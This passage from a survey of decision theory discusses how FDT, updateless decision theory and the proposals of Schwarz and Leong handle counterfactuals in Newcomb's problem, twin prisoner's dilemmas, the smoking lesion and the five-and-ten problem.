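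This argument works if the swap happens at the moment of choice. But if the agent had already been running *f* when the predictor examined her, the predictor would have examined *f*, and nothing impossible would have happened. The forecast then changes through ordinary physical influence, as it does for Spohn and for updateless CDT.

The argument is stronger against applying the idea to twins who developed the same function independently. If the agent had been a different kind of agent, her twin would still run the old function, so she gains nothing by supposing that she is a cooperator. For the twin's choice to change too, she must suppose either that their shared function returned something else, which is impossible, or that they would both have been different, which needs a reason. Schwarz's supposition therefore removes the impossibility in Newcomb's problem, but applying it to the twin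 dilemma still requires specifying who else changes with the agent.

Schwarz also describes a way to get cooperation without changing the decision theory. If an agent cares about her twin's welfare as much as her own, she should cooperate according to CDT. With the usual prizes, cooperating raises their combined winnings from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the twin cooperates, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the twin defects. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks this hardly matters because that situation practically never arises. However, this approach changes what the agent wants, so it doesn't settle what a selfish twin should do.

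### Supposing only what is consistent

Suppose a robot learns that its source code is program A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and confirms that A returns X. Under FDT, working out what would have happened if the robot had taken Y involves an impossible world in which A returned Y.

One response is to deny that there are any facts about what would have happened. While the robot is deliberating, it doesn't know what A returns, so X and Y are both possible as far as it knows. It can then choose based on what it can prove would follow from each action, as the proof-searching programs do. A robot that chooses this way takes one box against a perfect predictor and cooperates with an identical twin.

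This removes the distinction completely, because it treats both physical effects and matching outputs only as things that follow from the action. But it creates two serious problems. Anyone with time to run A knows that the robot takes X, so for her every statement beginning "if the robot takes Y" is trivially true, and she can't use such statements to judge whether the robot chose well. The robot may also prove too early what it will do, which is how the program in the five-and-ten problem came to take the $5.

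Another response is to let the source code vary with the policy. If the robot had taken Y, its code would not have been A, and it would have found some other program when it read its code. This supposition is consistent, but it requires a different past in which the programmers wrote something else. A predictor who read the code would have read the other program, so the robot takes one box. If its twin got its code from the same programmers, the twin would probably have been different too, so the robot cooperates. The case of an independent twin is harder, because we can't tell from the robot's own history what that twin's programmers would have written.

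A world that differs so much may also be a poor guide to this one. Suppose that going left has paid $10 in every round so far and going right pays $5. To evaluate going right, the robot imagines worlds whose programmers wrote code that goes right even after this experience. Some of those worlds may be strange in other ways. If going right pays $200 in a tenth of them and $5 in the rest, its average payoff is 0.1 × $200 + 0.9 × $5 = $24.50, and the robot goes right. One can reply that it would be even stranger for a program built to maximise its payoff to go right with its code unchanged. But the robot is now treating its choice as a sign of what sort of world produced it, as an EDT follower does with the lesion, and so it no longer distinguishes what its choice brings about from what it merely indicates.

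Leong also wants every imagined world to be consistent, and gets this by having the agent forget things. In his view, when a CDT follower who really defects imagines cooperating, she imagines someone who is a defector until the last moment and then "magically" cooperates. Imagining such a switch is a useful shortcut when the agent's past makes no difference to the rest of the problem, but it fails when a predictor has studied that past.

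The opaque version of Newcomb's problem requires no forgetting if we ask from outside which kind of agent ends up richer. In the transparent version with a perfect predictor, an agent who sees the million can only be a one-boxer, so only one choice is consistent with what she knows. Leong has her forget both what she will choose and that the box is full. Two consistent worlds remain, one in which she sees $1,000,000 and takes it, and one in which she sees an empty box and leaves with $1,000, and she prefers the first. But to compare them, she has to care about whoever reaches the end of the game, not only about the person looking at a full box. The predictor must also work out how a two-boxer would respond to seeing a full box, even though no two-boxer will ever see one.

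The same method deals with the five-and-ten problem. If the agent forgets that she maximises utility, she could have any probability *p* of taking the $5. Her expected payoff is $5*p* + $10(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is zero.

But sometimes she needs the knowledge she has just forgotten. Leong adds a later choice to transparent Newcomb. One-boxers can then take either $1,000 or $2,000, while two-boxers can take either nothing or $10,000,000. Without knowing how she will choose later, she can't say what either option is worth now. Leong therefore compares whole policies. The best one-boxing policy earns $1,002,000 and the best two-boxing policy earns $10,001,000, so here she should take both boxes.

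In the twin dilemma, the possible outcomes depend on what the agent forgets. If she forgets both choices but remembers that the programs are identical, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are consistent with what she remembers, so she cooperates. If she also forgets that the programs are identical, all four combinations are possible.

Leong embraces this dependence on knowledge. He imagines two people who can each choose A or B, and a predictor who knows that both will choose A. The predictor tells the first person that the second will choose A, and tells the second that their choices will match. Only the second person regards the two choices as linked. So Leong treats the distinction as a matter of what the agent knows or pretends not to know, not as a feature of the world. He hasn't given a general rule for what the agent should pretend not to know. His description of the method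 also has the agent substitute a slightly different function into every process that depends on hers, so she must already know which processes those are.

### Asking only what follows from an output

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, removes physical causation. Dai treats the agent as a program, S, and each possible world as a larger program that may run S in several places. Given the input it has received, the agent works out what each possible output of S would mathematically imply about how the larger programs run, and picks the output with the best results. It doesn't first discard the worlds that its observations seem to rule out.

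A short program for Newcomb's problem could run S once and fill box B if the answer is "one box", then run S again and carry out the answer. It pays $1,000,000 if S returns "one box" and $1,000 if S returns "two boxes". A program for the twin dilemma runs S once for each player, so cooperating pays $1,000,000 and defecting pays $1,000. If the agent drops a glass, it breaks because the world program calculates its fall. The agent doesn't need to be told that the breaking is a physical effect of her choice and that her twin's cooperation is not.

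MacDermott and colleagues report that Dai intended the theory to be evidential, but they prefer to classify it with FDT because it appears to rely on the same kind of dependence. They also think it differs from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion, though they caution that theories without formal definitions are hard to compare.

Writing the lesion problem as a program shows where the disagreement might come from. Suppose the part that calculates whether the agent gets cancer uses only the lesion and never runs S. Changing what S returns then seems not to affect the cancer, so the agent smokes, even if people who smoke usually have the lesion. But this reasoning relies on which parts of the program run S, and a predictor who proves what S returns without running it should still count as depending on S. If the agent instead relies only on what follows from "S returns 'smoke'", and S in fact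 returns "refrain", then everything follows, including that she gets cancer and that she doesn't. Dai's theory makes physical effects a special case of mathematical ones, but it still needs a way to tell which mathematical facts would change with S's output.
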